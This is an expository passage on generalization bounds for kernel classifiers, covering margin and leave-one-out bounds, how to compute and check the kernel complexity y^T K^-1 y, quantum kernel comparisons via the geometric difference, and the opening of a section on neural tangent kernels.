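0-1 error ≤ (share of training points with margin below γ) + 2B/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

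Rescaling f multiplies B and all the margins by the same number, so it no longer changes the bound. We can also choose γ after seeing the margins, because dividing f by γ gives a function with the same signs and norm ‖f‖/γ, and the inequality for radius ‖f‖/γ already covers that function. The list of radii from the previous section is enough, so we can compute the bound for many values of γ and keep the smallest.

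This helps when a few examples account for most of the norm. Suppose a sample of 10,000 contains 20 pairs of inputs with similarity 0.9 and opposite labels. Each pair has almost no similarity to anything else, and fitting the other 9,960 examples takes a squared norm of 30. Each pair adds 20, so fitting every label gives s = 430. With a list of 50 radii, the bound is 0.48. If we fit only one example from each pair, each pair adds 1, and s falls to 50. Leaving the other 20 examples unfitted adds 0.002 to the training term, but the bound falls to 0.22.

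Soft-margin support vector machines (SVMs) make a similar trade by minimising the hinge loss, max(1 − yf(x), 0), plus a penalty on the norm. *Mathematics of Data Science* notes that the hinge loss is never below the margin cost function, so minimising it also pushes down the training term of the bound.

Published margin bounds differ a lot in their constants. The bound in Ying and Campbell also covers learned kernels. For a single fixed kernel, its main terms add up to 12B/(γ√n), six times the term above. The sum is 1.2 when B/γ = 10 and n = 10,000.

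The best possible form of the margin bound is now known up to a constant. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, write p for the share of training points with margin at most γ. With b = B²/γ² between 1 and n, their theorem says that the 0-1 error is at most

p + c[√(p(b ln(e/p) + ln(e/δ))/n) + (b ln(en/b) + ln(e/δ))/n]

for all such functions at once. If p is a fixed fraction, the main term shrinks like √(b/n), as before. If p = 0, the square root disappears and the bound shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. The theorem doesn't give a value for c, so it cannot certify a particular classifier. It does show that the 1/√n rate is too pessimistic for a classifier that fits all its training data with a margin.

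### The leave-one-out argument

The hard-margin SVM is the function of smallest norm with yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example. The interpolant also satisfies these constraints, so the SVM's squared norm is at most s. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1974 that the SVM's expected error shrinks like 1/n. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (Raginsky and Recht, 2026) gives a short proof whose main step involves no probability.

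The solution has the form f = Σ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, ·) with αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ is positive only for examples whose margin is exactly 1. Expanding the squared norm therefore gives ‖f‖² = Σ αᵢyᵢf(xᵢ) = Σ αᵢ.

Now remove example i and retrain. Let m be the amount by which the margin of the new function at xᵢ falls short of 1, or zero if it doesn't fall short. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, we can limit the effect of putting the example back from both sides:

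- The squared norm rises by at least m². The function must change by at least m at xᵢ, which takes a change of norm at least m. Because the retrained function was the smallest one satisfying the other constraints, the squared norm of the change adds in full.
- The squared norm rises by at most αᵢ². This follows from duality: if we delete the i-th term from the full solution, the remaining coefficients give a lower limit on the norm of the retrained function.

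Hence m ≤ αᵢ. If the retrained function gets example i wrong, m is at least 1, so αᵢ is at least 1. The coefficients add up to ‖f‖², so at most ‖f‖² examples can be leave-one-out mistakes. With a squared norm of 100 and 10,000 examples, the leave-one-out error is at most 1%.

If the examples are independent, testing on the one we left out is equivalent to testing on a new one. The expected error of an SVM trained on n examples is therefore at most the expected value of ‖f‖²/(n + 1), where f is the SVM trained on n + 1 examples. Raginsky and Recht note that this upper bound matches the best lower bound for the problem.

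The minimum-norm interpolant has a similar property. Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, go through the data in order and predict each label with the interpolant of the earlier examples. They prove that

(prediction error)² = d² × (increase in s),

where d is the distance in feature space from the new bump to the span of the earlier ones. In the earlier example of two inputs with similarity 0.9 and opposite labels, the first interpolant outputs 0.9 at the second input, where the label is −1. The squared error is 1.9² = 3.61, and d² = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Dividing gives an increase of 19, which takes s from 1 to 20.

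Since d is at most 1 when k(x, x) = 1, the squared errors over the whole sequence add up to at most s. Every mistake has a squared error of at least 1, so there are at most s mistakes, whatever the order of the data. For independent examples, the average expected error of the successive interpolants is therefore at most E[s]/n. To extend this bound to the final interpolant, Liang and Recht assume that the expected error does not rise as the sample grows. Without that assumption, they prove a bound of the same size for the average of the successive interpolants.

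These bounds limit the average over samples, so they do not guarantee anything about one particular sample. Markov's inequality can turn them into bounds that hold with a stated probability. For example, if the expected error is at most 0.01, the error is at most 0.20 with probability at least 95%. However, this requires a bound on the expected squared norm, which we cannot determine from one sample.

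### High-probability bounds for separable data

The sharpest current high-probability version comes from Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*. For a hard-margin SVM without an intercept and a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever the SVM exists,

0-1 error ≤ (C/n)(‖f‖² + ln(1/δ)), with C < 648.

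Here ‖f‖ is the norm of the trained SVM, so no list of radii is necessary. The proof extends the leave-one-out argument to leaving out ℓ examples at once. The average of the ℓ-th power of the error is the probability that an SVM gets ℓ new examples all wrong. This probability equals the expected fraction of ℓ-element subsets of a larger sample that are entirely misclassified when an SVM is trained on the remaining examples. Hanneke and Kontorovich show that if the squared norm is at most b, at most e^(8b+2ℓ) subsets can be entirely misclassified. A bound on the average of a high power of the error limits the probability of large errors much more tightly than a bound on the average error does.

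This rate is the best possible up to the constant, and it lacks the logarithm in the bound by Larsen and Schalburg. A lower bound by Grønlund and colleagues, which Larsen and Schalburg restate, shows that any bound that holds for every separating function must include the logarithm. The new theorem avoids it by covering only the separating function with the smallest norm.

The constant makes the theorem useless for moderate sample sizes. With ‖f‖² = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound stays above 1 until n is about 67,000. It stays above the clipped loss's bound of 24.1/√n until n is about 7.7 million, where both are just under 0.01.

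Another line of work gives bounds with much smaller constants. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, study classifiers that depend on only q of the training examples and do not change if we remove any of the others. If we split the sample into 2q equal blocks, some q of the blocks contain all of those q examples. Training on those blocks alone gives the same classifier, and the other half of the sample is a test set on which it makes no mistakes. There are fewer than 4^q ways to choose the blocks, so a union bound over them adds only q ln 4 to the usual ln(1/δ).

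Their result for SVMs uses the dimension of the feature space to limit q, so it says nothing about a Gaussian kernel, whose feature space has infinite dimension. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, remove this obstacle by allowing q to depend on the data. If q is less than n/2 and the classifier makes no training mistakes,

0-1 error ≤ (2/(n − 2q))(q ln 4 + ln((q + 1)(q + 2)/δ)).

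For a hard-margin SVM, q can be the number of support vectors (examples with αᵢ > 0). With n = 10,000, the bound is 0.16 for 500 support vectors and stays below 1/2 up to about 1,300 support vectors. But a small norm does not ensure a small q. For example, suppose 10,000 inputs all have the same label and similarity 0.9 to one another. An SVM without an intercept then has a squared norm of about 1.11, but all 10,000 examples are support vectors. The SVM theorem in the 2020 paper assumes that the norm limits q in this way, so its constants are not safe to use. The 2026 proof does not depend on this assumption.

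The perceptron avoids this problem. It starts from f = 0 and adds yᵢk(xᵢ, ·) to f each time it gets example i wrong, cycling through the sample until it completes a pass without mistakes. The final classifier depends only on the examples the perceptron got wrong along the way. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, Novikoff's theorem bounds the total number of mistakes by the squared norm of the hard-margin SVM, and so by s. We can also count the mistakes and use that number as q.

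The table compares these guarantees when δ = 0.05 and s = 100 at every sample size. It assumes a squared norm of 100 for the SVM and the full 100 mistakes for the perceptron.

| Guarantee | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolant, clipped loss | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| Hard-margin SVM, 2026 theorem | above 1 | above 1 | 0.067 |
| Perceptron, counting mistakes | 0.38 | 0.031 | 0.0003 |
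| Hard-margin SVM, expected error only | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

When s is small enough for a norm bound to be informative, someone who is free to choose the classifier can get a much better certificate by training a perceptron with the same kernel. This certificate covers only the perceptron and requires data that the kernel can separate. The margin bound is still the one to use for a classifier that makes some training mistakes.

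### From squared error to excess 0-1 error

When labels are noisy, even a perfect classifier has a positive error, and the squared error can be a very loose bound on the 0-1 error. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random. The best prediction under squared loss is then +0.8 or −0.8, which has a squared error of 0.36, although its sign is wrong only 10% of the time. Calibration inequalities avoid this problem by comparing excess errors, the amounts by which each error exceeds its lowest possible value.

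Let g(x) be the average label at input x, which is the function that minimises squared error. The best classifier predicts the sign of g(x). A classifier that predicts the opposite sign at x has an extra error probability of |g(x)| there, so the excess 0-1 error is the average of |g(X)| over the inputs where f and g disagree in sign. At those inputs |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ |g(x)|, and so

excess 0-1 error ≤ E|f(X) − g(X)| ≤ √(E(f(X) − g(X))²).

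The quantity under the square root is the excess squared error. The corresponding inequality for the hinge loss has no square root. Ying and Campbell restate the known result that the excess 0-1 error is at most the excess hinge loss.

The square root turns a small excess squared error into a much larger bound on the excess 0-1 error. For example, 0.001 becomes 0.032. But if the labels are never close to a coin flip, so that |g(x)| ≥ h everywhere, then |g| ≤ g²/h ≤ (f − g)²/h wherever the signs disagree. The excess 0-1 error is then at most the excess squared error divided by h. With h = 0.5, the same excess squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.002.

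The low-noise condition, often named after Alexandre Tsybakov, covers the cases in between. It says that inputs with nearly random labels are rare:

P(0 < |g(X)| ≤ t) ≤ At^a for every t > 0.

To use it, we treat inputs with |g| ≤ t separately from the others. They contribute at most t × At^a to the excess 0-1 error. The other inputs contribute at most E/t, where E is the excess squared error, by the same argument as for h. Choosing t to make the two contributions equal gives

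excess 0-1 error ≤ 2A^(1/(2+a)) E^((1+a)/(2+a)).

With A = a = 1 and E = 0.001, the limit is 0.02. As a grows, the exponent rises from 1/2 towards 1, so the 0-1 error shrinks almost as fast as the squared error.

Ying and Campbell instead limit how often inputs fall where a separating function in the RKHS is close to zero. If the probability that the function's value is within t of zero shrinks like t^θ, they prove a rate of n^(−θ/(3θ+2)), ignoring logarithms, for SVMs that also learn the width of a Gaussian kernel. Even when θ is infinite, meaning the classes have a strict gap between them, this rate is only n^(−1/3). The slow rate comes from the proof, which must balance the penalty on the norm against the sampling error and does not use the leave-one-out argument.

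In favourable cases the excess 0-1 error can shrink exponentially with the sample size n. Suppose that |g(x)| ≥ h everywhere and that g belongs to the RKHS of a kernel with k(x, x) = 1. If ‖f − g‖ < h, then f(x) is within h of g(x) at every input, so f always has the right sign and its excess 0-1 error is zero. The probability that kernel ridge regression with a small enough fixed penalty fails to achieve this shrinks exponentially with n, so the expected excess 0-1 error does too. The squared error levels off above its minimum because the penalty stays fixed.

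None of these results gives a guarantee from the sample alone, because h, A and a are assumptions about g, which is unknown. The results are more useful for predicting how quickly a method will improve with more data.

### Correct signs from poor regression

A classifier needs only the right sign, so it can be accurate even if its outputs are far from the labels. A function that outputs 0.1 for every positive example and −0.1 for every negative one makes no mistakes. Yet its clipped absolute loss is 0.9, and its squared error is 0.81, only slightly below the 1 we get by always outputting zero. Liang and Recht similarly worry that forcing a function to equal the labels exactly may be "unnecessarily aggressive" if we only want the right sign.

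The clipped-loss bound can fail completely in such cases. An example is an artificial kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs, ρ for different inputs of the same class, and −ρ for inputs of opposite classes. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 1/90,000, every coefficient of the interpolant has size 0.9. At a training input, that input's own term contributes 0.9 of the output and all the other terms together contribute 0.1. At a new input, the output has size 0.1 and always has the correct sign. The 0-1 error is therefore zero, but s = 9,000 and the leading term of the bound is 1.9.

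The hard-margin SVM equals the interpolant here, so switching to it doesn't help. The leave-one-out argument gives an error bound of 0.9, although the actual leave-one-out error is zero. Liang and Recht cite work by Muthukumar and colleagues on less artificial models in which every training point is a support vector and the SVM again equals the interpolant.

Most of the norm in this example comes from spikes at the training inputs, and these spikes don't affect predictions on new inputs. Away from the training inputs, the classifier is 0.1 times a function that equals +1 on one class and −1 on the other. Under a kernel that equals 1 within a class and −1 between classes, this part has norm 0.1 and a margin of 0.1 on every training example. Its ratio B/γ is 1, and the margin bound is 0.06.

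In practice nobody has a kernel built from the true classes, but the same approach can work for a kernel that is the sum of a broad part and a very narrow part. If new inputs are almost never close enough to a training input for the narrow part to affect the prediction, one can keep the coefficients, drop the narrow part, and compute the norm and the training margins with the broad kernel. The broad kernel has to be listed as a candidate before anyone sees the data.

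## Computing yᵀK⁻¹y and comparing kernels with it

Computing the kernel complexity s takes one matrix factorisation, and anyone who has the training inputs and labels can repeat it. For the minimum-norm interpolant, the procedure is:

1. Fix the kernel and its bandwidth before looking at the data, or list the candidates.
2. Compute K and multiply it by n/tr(K), so that its trace is n.
3. Find the Cholesky factor of K, the lower-triangular matrix L with K = LLᵀ.
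4. Solve Lz = y for z and then Lᵀα = z for α, which gives the solution of Kα = y.
5. Report s = yᵀα, along with n, the kernel and the bandwidth.

Without step 2, s would depend on arbitrary units. Multiplying the kernel by 100 divides s by 100, although the interpolant stays the same. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels already have trace n. If a kernel's diagonal values vary, dividing by the measured trace makes the scaled kernel depend on the sample. This dependence is fine for comparing kernels, but a certificate should keep the original units, including for the radii, and use 2B√tr(K)/n as the main term.

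Step 4 also gives s at every smaller sample size from the same factorisation, because s = z₁² + … + zₙ² and the first m terms add up to the complexity of the first m examples. Each zᵢ² is the increase in s from Liang and Recht's identity, and Lᵢᵢ is their distance d. The interpolant of the earlier examples therefore predicts yᵢ − Lᵢᵢzᵢ on the i-th example, and we can count how often that prediction has the wrong sign. For two inputs with similarity 0.9 and opposite labels, z is (1, −4.36), and the squares add up to 20, the value of s found earlier.

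The factorisation takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations. At n = 10,000 this takes an ordinary computer a few seconds or minutes, and K fills 0.8 gigabytes. At n = 100,000 it takes a thousand times as many operations, and K fills 80 gigabytes. Tanner, Kam and Wang (2026), in *Non-variational supervised quantum kernel methods*, point out that filling in K also takes on the order of n² kernel evaluations, which can take longer than the factorisation if each evaluation is slow.

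For larger samples, people use iterative solvers and stop them early. The resulting vector α does not give yᵀα = s, but the uniform bound still applies to the function with coefficients α if we include its training loss. By Cauchy–Schwarz, any α also gives the lower bound s ≥ (yᵀα)²/(αᵀKα).

### Which labels give a small s

Let λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₙ be the eigenvalues of K, with eigenvectors vᵢ of length 1. Then

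s = Σ (vᵢᵀy)²/λᵢ.

For ±1 labels the numerators add up to n, so s is n times a weighted average of 1/λᵢ. Labels that lie along the top eigenvectors give a small s. If y is a multiple of v₁, then s = n/λ₁, which is at least 1 because no eigenvalue can exceed the trace.

A small part of y can contribute most of s if it lies along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. Suppose that n = 10,000, nine eigenvalues equal 1,000, and the other 9,991 are about 0.1. If 99% of the squared length of y lies along the top nine eigenvectors, that part adds only 9.9 to s, while the remaining 1% adds about 1,000. The total is about 1,010, so the leading term 2√(s/n) is about 0.64.

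Dividing by small eigenvalues also magnifies rounding errors. Double-precision arithmetic is accurate to about one part in 10¹⁶, and the relative error in s can be λ₁/λₙ times as large. This easily becomes a problem with a Gaussian kernel. For example, two inputs 10⁻⁸ bandwidths apart have a similarity so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, which makes the stored K singular. The Cholesky routine usually stops with an error in such cases, as it should.

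When K has no inverse, a common workaround is to replace K⁻¹ with the pseudoinverse, which ignores the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. Tanner and colleagues define s this way. This is dangerous for a certificate because the pseudoinverse also ignores any part of the labels along those eigenvectors. If the sample consists of one input that appears twice with opposite labels, the pseudoinverse gives s = 0, the best possible value, even though no function fits both labels. This s is the squared norm of the best least-squares fit, which is the zero function, and a valid bound must also add that function's training loss of 1.

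### Adding a ridge

Kernel ridge regression minimises Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖², where λ without a subscript is a penalty that we choose. The solution has coefficients α = (K + λI)⁻¹y. Adding λ to every eigenvalue makes the calculation stable, but the fitted function no longer interpolates. Its squared norm is

‖f‖² = yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹K(K + λI)⁻¹y = Σ λᵢ(vᵢᵀy)²/(λᵢ + λ)²,

and the vector of training residuals is y − Kα = λα. A guarantee needs both quantities. Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2021), in *Power of data in quantum machine learning*, prove a bound of this kind with a separate term for the training error, and a tutorial by Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Quantum Machine Learning*, restates it. With the clipped loss and a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the version for classification is

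0-1 error ≤ (1/n) Σ min(λ|αᵢ|, 1) + 2‖f‖/√n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n),

before the correction for a norm read off after training. The training term is at most the root-mean-square residual, √(λ²yᵀ(K + λI)⁻²y/n).

The table applies this to the example with nine large eigenvalues. It uses the root-mean-square residual for the training term and leaves out the last term, which is the same in every row.

| λ | ‖f‖² | Training term | 2‖f‖/√n | Sum |
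|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,010 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 260 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 18 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The ridge removes most of the norm due to the hard-to-fit 1% of y and adds only about 0.1 to the training term. We can try any number of λ values and keep the best, because the uniform bound covers every function in the ball.

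yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y is easily reported as s by mistake, because it looks like s with a small correction. It equals ‖f‖² plus 1/λ times the sum of squared residuals. It is always below s and falls towards zero as λ grows, even though the fitted function also shrinks to zero and no longer fits the data. In the example it is 10 at λ = 100. Using that value as the s of an interpolant would give a leading term of 0.06 and no training loss, while the correct sum of the two terms is 0.19.

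The formula is valid for a modified kernel that adds λ whenever its two inputs are identical, since the kernel matrix is then K + λI. This covers the common practice of adding a small number such as 10⁻⁶ to the diagonal for numerical stability. Under the modified kernel, yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y is the exact kernel complexity and the trace is (1 + λ)n, so the main term is 2√((1 + λ)yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y/n), with no training loss. The modified interpolant makes the same predictions as the ridge solution except at the training inputs, so the bound covers both if new inputs never repeat training inputs. Because λ is part of the kernel, we have to fix it in advance or include it in the list of candidates.

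### Checking s with alignment and random labels

The lower limit s ≥ (yᵀα)²/(αᵀKα) gives a quick check if we set α = y:

s ≥ n²/(yᵀKy).

The denominator, yᵀKy, is the total similarity of pairs with equal labels minus the total similarity of pairs with opposite labels, so we can compute it without solving any equations. Kernel alignment puts the same quantity on a standard scale: A = yᵀKy/(n‖K‖_F), where ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. When K has trace n, ‖K‖_F is at most n, so s ≥ 1/A and poor alignment forces s to be large. At n = 1,000, the bound for an interpolant exceeds 1/2 once s passes about 34, so an alignment below about 0.03 rules out a useful bound.

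Good alignment does not ensure a small s. In the example with nine large eigenvalues, n²/(yᵀKy) is 10.1, while s is 1,010. Computing s involves dividing by the eigenvalues, but computing yᵀKy involves multiplying by them, so the 1% of y that dominates s adds little to yᵀKy. s equals n²/(yᵀKy) only when y is an eigenvector of K, as in every two-input example so far.

The other check is to replace the labels with independent coin flips. The expected value of yᵢyⱼ is then 0 for i ≠ j and 1 for i = j, so only the diagonal of K⁻¹ contributes:

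E[s] = tr(K⁻¹) = Σ 1/λᵢ ≥ n²/Σλᵢ = n.

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz again, and the last step uses tr(K) = n. When s ≥ n, the leading term 2√(s/n) is at least 2, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for labels that nobody can predict. In the running example, tr(K⁻¹) is about 100,000, so the real labels, with s = 1,010, are far easier to fit than random ones. Partly random labels fall in between.

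Random labels also test the code. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, an interpolant with s below 527 would have a bound below 1/2, so random labels can give such a small s in at most 5% of draws, for any kernel fixed in advance. Each new draw can reuse the factor L and takes only about n² operations. A program that often returns values below 527 on random labels has a mistake, such as a pseudoinverse, a wrong ridge formula or a missing normalisation.

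### A test for quantum kernels

Quantum computing researchers have done the most to develop s as a test. A quantum kernel uses a circuit that turns each input x into a quantum state ρ(x) of one or more qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. The kernel is k(x, x′) = Tr(ρ(x)ρ(x′)), the overlap of the two states. For the states people normally use, it equals 1 when the inputs are identical, so K has trace n. This overlap may be very hard to compute on an ordinary ("classical") computer, so some researchers hoped that quantum kernels would predict better than classical ones.

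Huang and colleagues showed that a function can be hard to compute without being hard to learn. In their setting, the label of x is the average result of measuring some quantity O after a further quantum circuit has acted on ρ(x). The label is a number between −1 and 1 and has no noise. Suppose the state encodes x, a vector of p numbers, in its amplitudes. Then the label is a quadratic function of those numbers, with p² coefficients, even if it is infeasible to compute from a description of the circuit. A learner using the classical kernel (xᵀx′)² can learn it to an average error of ε from p²/ε² examples, up to a constant factor.

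That result follows from their general bound. If h is the interpolant, with outputs clipped to the range from −1 to 1, and f is the true function, then with high probability

E|h(X) − f(X)| ≤ c√(s/n).

The main text does not specify the constant c. That doesn't matter for ranking two kernels on the same data, because c and n are the same for both. But without a value for c the inequality cannot certify an error rate.

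The appendix gives a bound with explicit constants, which for an interpolant is 8⌈√s⌉/√n + 6√(ln(4/δ)/2n), where ⌈√s⌉ is the norm rounded up to a whole number. With δ = 0.05 and n = 600, the training size in some of the paper's experiments, the bound is 0.69 for a norm of 1 and 1.02 for a norm of 2. Always answering zero has an average error of at most 1, so the bound is vacuous here for any norm above 1. The constant 8 was 2 before a simplification that merges a logarithmic term into the main one. The bound is on the average absolute error, and it limits the 0-1 error only if the true labels are ±1.

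Constants copied from later accounts are worth checking against the proof. One formula in Du and colleagues has 5s/n as its main term, but the steps before and after it have √(s/n) in place of s/n. At s = 100 and n = 10,000, the term is 0.05 as printed and 0.5 with the square root.

### The geometric difference

Let K_C and K_Q be the matrices of a classical and a quantum kernel on the same inputs, both with trace n, and let s_C and s_Q be their complexities for the same labels. Huang and colleagues define the geometric difference g by

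g² = the largest eigenvalue of √K_Q K_C⁻¹ √K_Q.

To see what g measures, write the labels as y = √K_Q u. Then s_Q = uᵀu and s_C = uᵀ(√K_Q K_C⁻¹ √K_Q)u, and so

s_C ≤ g²s_Q.

The two sides are equal when u is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. So g² is the largest ratio s_C/s_Q that any labels could produce on these inputs, and we can compute it before collecting labels. When the traces are equal, g² is at least 1.

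Two inputs are enough to show that g depends on the order of the kernels. Suppose their similarity is 0.5 under the classical kernel and 0.9 under the quantum kernel. With the values of s found earlier for two inputs, the ratio s_C/s_Q is 1.33/1.05 = 1.27 for equal labels and 4/20 = 0.2 for opposite labels. So g² is 1.27, and the norm under the classical kernel is never much larger than under the quantum one. If we swap the kernels, g² is 5.

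The test then works like this:

1. Compute g for a range of tuned classical kernels and take the smallest value. If it is far below √n, no labels can make the classical bound much worse than the quantum one, and the test ends there.
2. If g is comparable to √n, compute s_C and s_Q with the real labels. If s_C is far below n, the classical kernel already has a good bound.
3. If s_C is comparable to n and s_Q is far below n, a quantum advantage is possible. If both are comparable to n, neither kernel has a useful bound.

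The threshold is √n because s_Q is at least 1 for ±1 labels. For s_C to reach n while s_Q stays near 1, g² has to be about n.

For some encodings, the test can rule out a quantum advantage for every circuit that might have produced the labels. When the quantum kernel uses the same encoding as the labels, s_Q is at most min(d, Tr(O²)), where d is the rank of K_Q. The bound Tr(O²) follows from s ≤ ‖f*‖², because the target function has squared norm at most Tr(O²). This bound is rarely useful, because Tr(O²) is 2³⁰, or about a billion, for a typical measurement on 30 qubits. But if d is far below n and g is small, a classical kernel can learn the output of any circuit that acts on the encoded states.

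These comparisons are between upper bounds on the errors, not the errors themselves. Huang and colleagues write that a small g guarantees similar or better predictions from the classical method, but the inequality only guarantees a similar bound. Tanner and colleagues present a large g, a large s_C and a small s_Q as necessary but not sufficient conditions for an advantage. For the 0-1 error, they are not all necessary, since the artificial kernel in the previous section had s = 9,000 at n = 10,000 and made no mistakes on new inputs. Huang and colleagues similarly note that when a quantum kernel's outputs are nearly zero, their signs could still be right, but reading them from a quantum computer could take exponentially many measurements.

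### What the simulations found

Huang and colleagues tested these ideas by simulating up to 30 qubits on classical computers. They took clothing images from the Fashion-MNIST data set, reduced each image to one number per qubit, and tried three ways of encoding those numbers as quantum states. One task was to tell dresses from shirts. In the others, a simulated quantum circuit generated the labels. The classical kernel matrices have very small eigenvalues, which would inflate g, so they computed g with a small ridge. They then took the smallest g among those for a linear kernel and Gaussian kernels of nine widths.

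The original quantum kernel did poorly because the states of different inputs become almost orthogonal as the number of qubits grows. K_Q then approaches the identity matrix, as K_C does for a very narrow Gaussian kernel, so s_Q is close to n and g is close to 1. With 600 training examples, classical methods matched or beat the quantum kernel whenever g was small. This was true even when the labels came from a quantum circuit with the same encoding as the quantum kernel, which gave that kernel an advantage.

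An extreme example in their appendix has inputs made of two-valued coordinates, one per qubit, and a label that depends only on the last coordinate. A linear model can learn this label from about as many examples as there are qubits. Under the quantum kernel, different inputs have similarity exactly zero, so the interpolant outputs zero for every input outside the training set. With 30 qubits, it would need more than 500 million examples to get the average error below 1/2.

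To avoid this, they proposed a "projected" quantum kernel, which measures each qubit separately and applies a Gaussian kernel to the results. It had a larger g, but on the tasks above it showed only a mild advantage, with one of the three encodings.

The clear advantage appeared on labels they designed to produce it. They solved the eigenvalue problem behind g to find real-valued labels with s_Q = 1 and s_C = g², converted these to ±1, and replaced a random 10% with coin flips. On these labels the projected kernel was more accurate than the best classical method by over 20% at the larger sizes. The advantage also held against random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, which were not part of the calculation of g. It shrank as the training set grew. Since rounding to ±1 and adding noise both change s, the values 1 and g² do not apply to the labels the classifiers received. The experiment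 supports g as a guide to where a gap is possible, but it provides little evidence about labels that were not designed to produce one.

### Later reviews and applications

In an April 2026 review, Tanner and colleagues are cautious about finding such a gap in practice. When the encoded states are nearly orthogonal, the quantum kernel is narrow and s is close to n. One remedy is to multiply the inputs by a number below 1 before encoding them, which widens the kernel much as a larger bandwidth would. Canatar and colleagues found that this makes the last-coordinate problem learnable. But Slattery and colleagues then measured g for quantum kernels tuned this way on classical data sets and found it small, which means that a classical kernel could replace them.

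Tanner and colleagues also report that, in benchmark studies, quantum kernels rarely beat carefully tuned classical kernels by a consistent or statistically significant amount. Some earlier claims of an advantage may have come from tuning the quantum kernels more thoroughly than the classical ones. However, for a classification problem built on the discrete logarithm, Liu and colleagues proved that a quantum kernel succeeds where every efficient classical learner fails, assuming that discrete logarithms are hard to compute classically.

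On real quantum hardware, measurement adds another source of error to s, because the computer estimates each kernel value by running a circuit many times and counting outcomes. With 1,024 runs, the standard error of a single entry can be as large as 0.016. Independent errors of that size can shift the eigenvalues of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix by about 1, which makes any smaller eigenvalues unreliable, along with any s that depends on them. If the true overlaps are exponentially small, every off-diagonal count is likely to be zero. The measured K is then exactly the identity, and s equals n.

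A recent application shows how the test can mislead on a small sample. Adams, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Kernel Machine Learning for Autonomous Materials Science*, used a 25-qubit kernel to classify 20 X-ray diffraction patterns from an alloy of iron, gallium and palladium into five structural phases. They ran it on a quantum computer made by IonQ, which partly funded the work and employs two of the co-authors. They report these values:

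| Kernel | g | s |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum, simulated | 10.7 | 19.4 |
| Quantum, measured | 10.9 | 20.3 |
| Cosine similarity | – | 36.9 |
| Gaussian | – | 37.2 |

With n = 20, √n is about 4.5, so g is above the threshold. The classical kernels also have an s almost twice as large as the quantum kernel's. Adams and colleagues concluded that the quantum kernel might need less training data, but in experiments it beat the Gaussian kernel only with about 10 to 15 training examples. The cosine kernel beat both, despite having nearly the same s as the Gaussian kernel. When Adams and colleagues designed labels to make s as large as possible for the cosine kernel, its accuracy did fall well below the quantum kernel's.

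These values of s could not have supported a prediction for the real labels. The identity matrix, which describes a kernel that gives no information about new inputs, has s = 20. The quantum kernel has about the same value, and both classical kernels have worse values, although one of them was the most accurate. Even the lowest value, 19.4, gives a leading term of 1.97. The formula also fails for five classes. Adams and colleagues replace yᵢyⱼ with +1 for equal labels and −1 for different ones, which is correct for two classes, but with five the resulting sum is not the squared norm of any function and would be negative for some kernels.

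For two-class labels, comparing s is informative only if at least one of the kernels has s well below n.

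## Applying the bound to trained neural networks

A neural network does not come with a kernel, so it has no RKHS norm to put into the bounds above. But the weights of a very wide network move so little during training that the network behaves approximately like regression with a fixed kernel. The kernel complexity s for that kernel then gives a bound on the network's 0-1 error.

### The neural tangent kernel

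Let f(w, x) be the output of a network with weights w on input x. The gradient ∇f(w, x) lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, is the inner product of two such gradients:

k(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(w, x), ∇f(w, x′)⟩.

Two inputs are similar under this kernel if a small change in the weights that raises the output at one also tends to raise it at the other.

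To see why this kernel matters, consider one step of gradient descent on the squared loss ½Σ(f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ)². With learning rate η, the step subtracts ηΣ(f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(w, xᵢ) from the weights. To first order, the output at any input x then changes by

−η Σ (f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ) k(x, xᵢ).

Each training error therefore shifts the output at x in proportion to the similarity k(x, xᵢ). If k stayed fixed, this would be gradient descent for kernel regression, and a network that started with zero output would end at the minimum-norm interpolant. In general k changes during training, because the gradients depend on the weights. But Jacot and colleagues showed that under suitable scaling, as the width goes to infinity, k approaches a kernel that stays constant during training. This limit depends on the architecture and on how the initial weights are drawn, but not on the labels.

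### A bound for wide two-layer networks

Arora and colleagues used this to prove an error bound for the network

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣ max(wᵣᵀx, 0),

which has one hidden layer of m neurons. A neuron is "on" for an input x if wᵣᵀx is positive, and otherwise it outputs zero (this is the ReLU activation). All inputs have length 1. The output weights aᵣ are random signs that never change. The vectors wᵣ start as Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation κ, and gradient descent trains only these, using squared loss.

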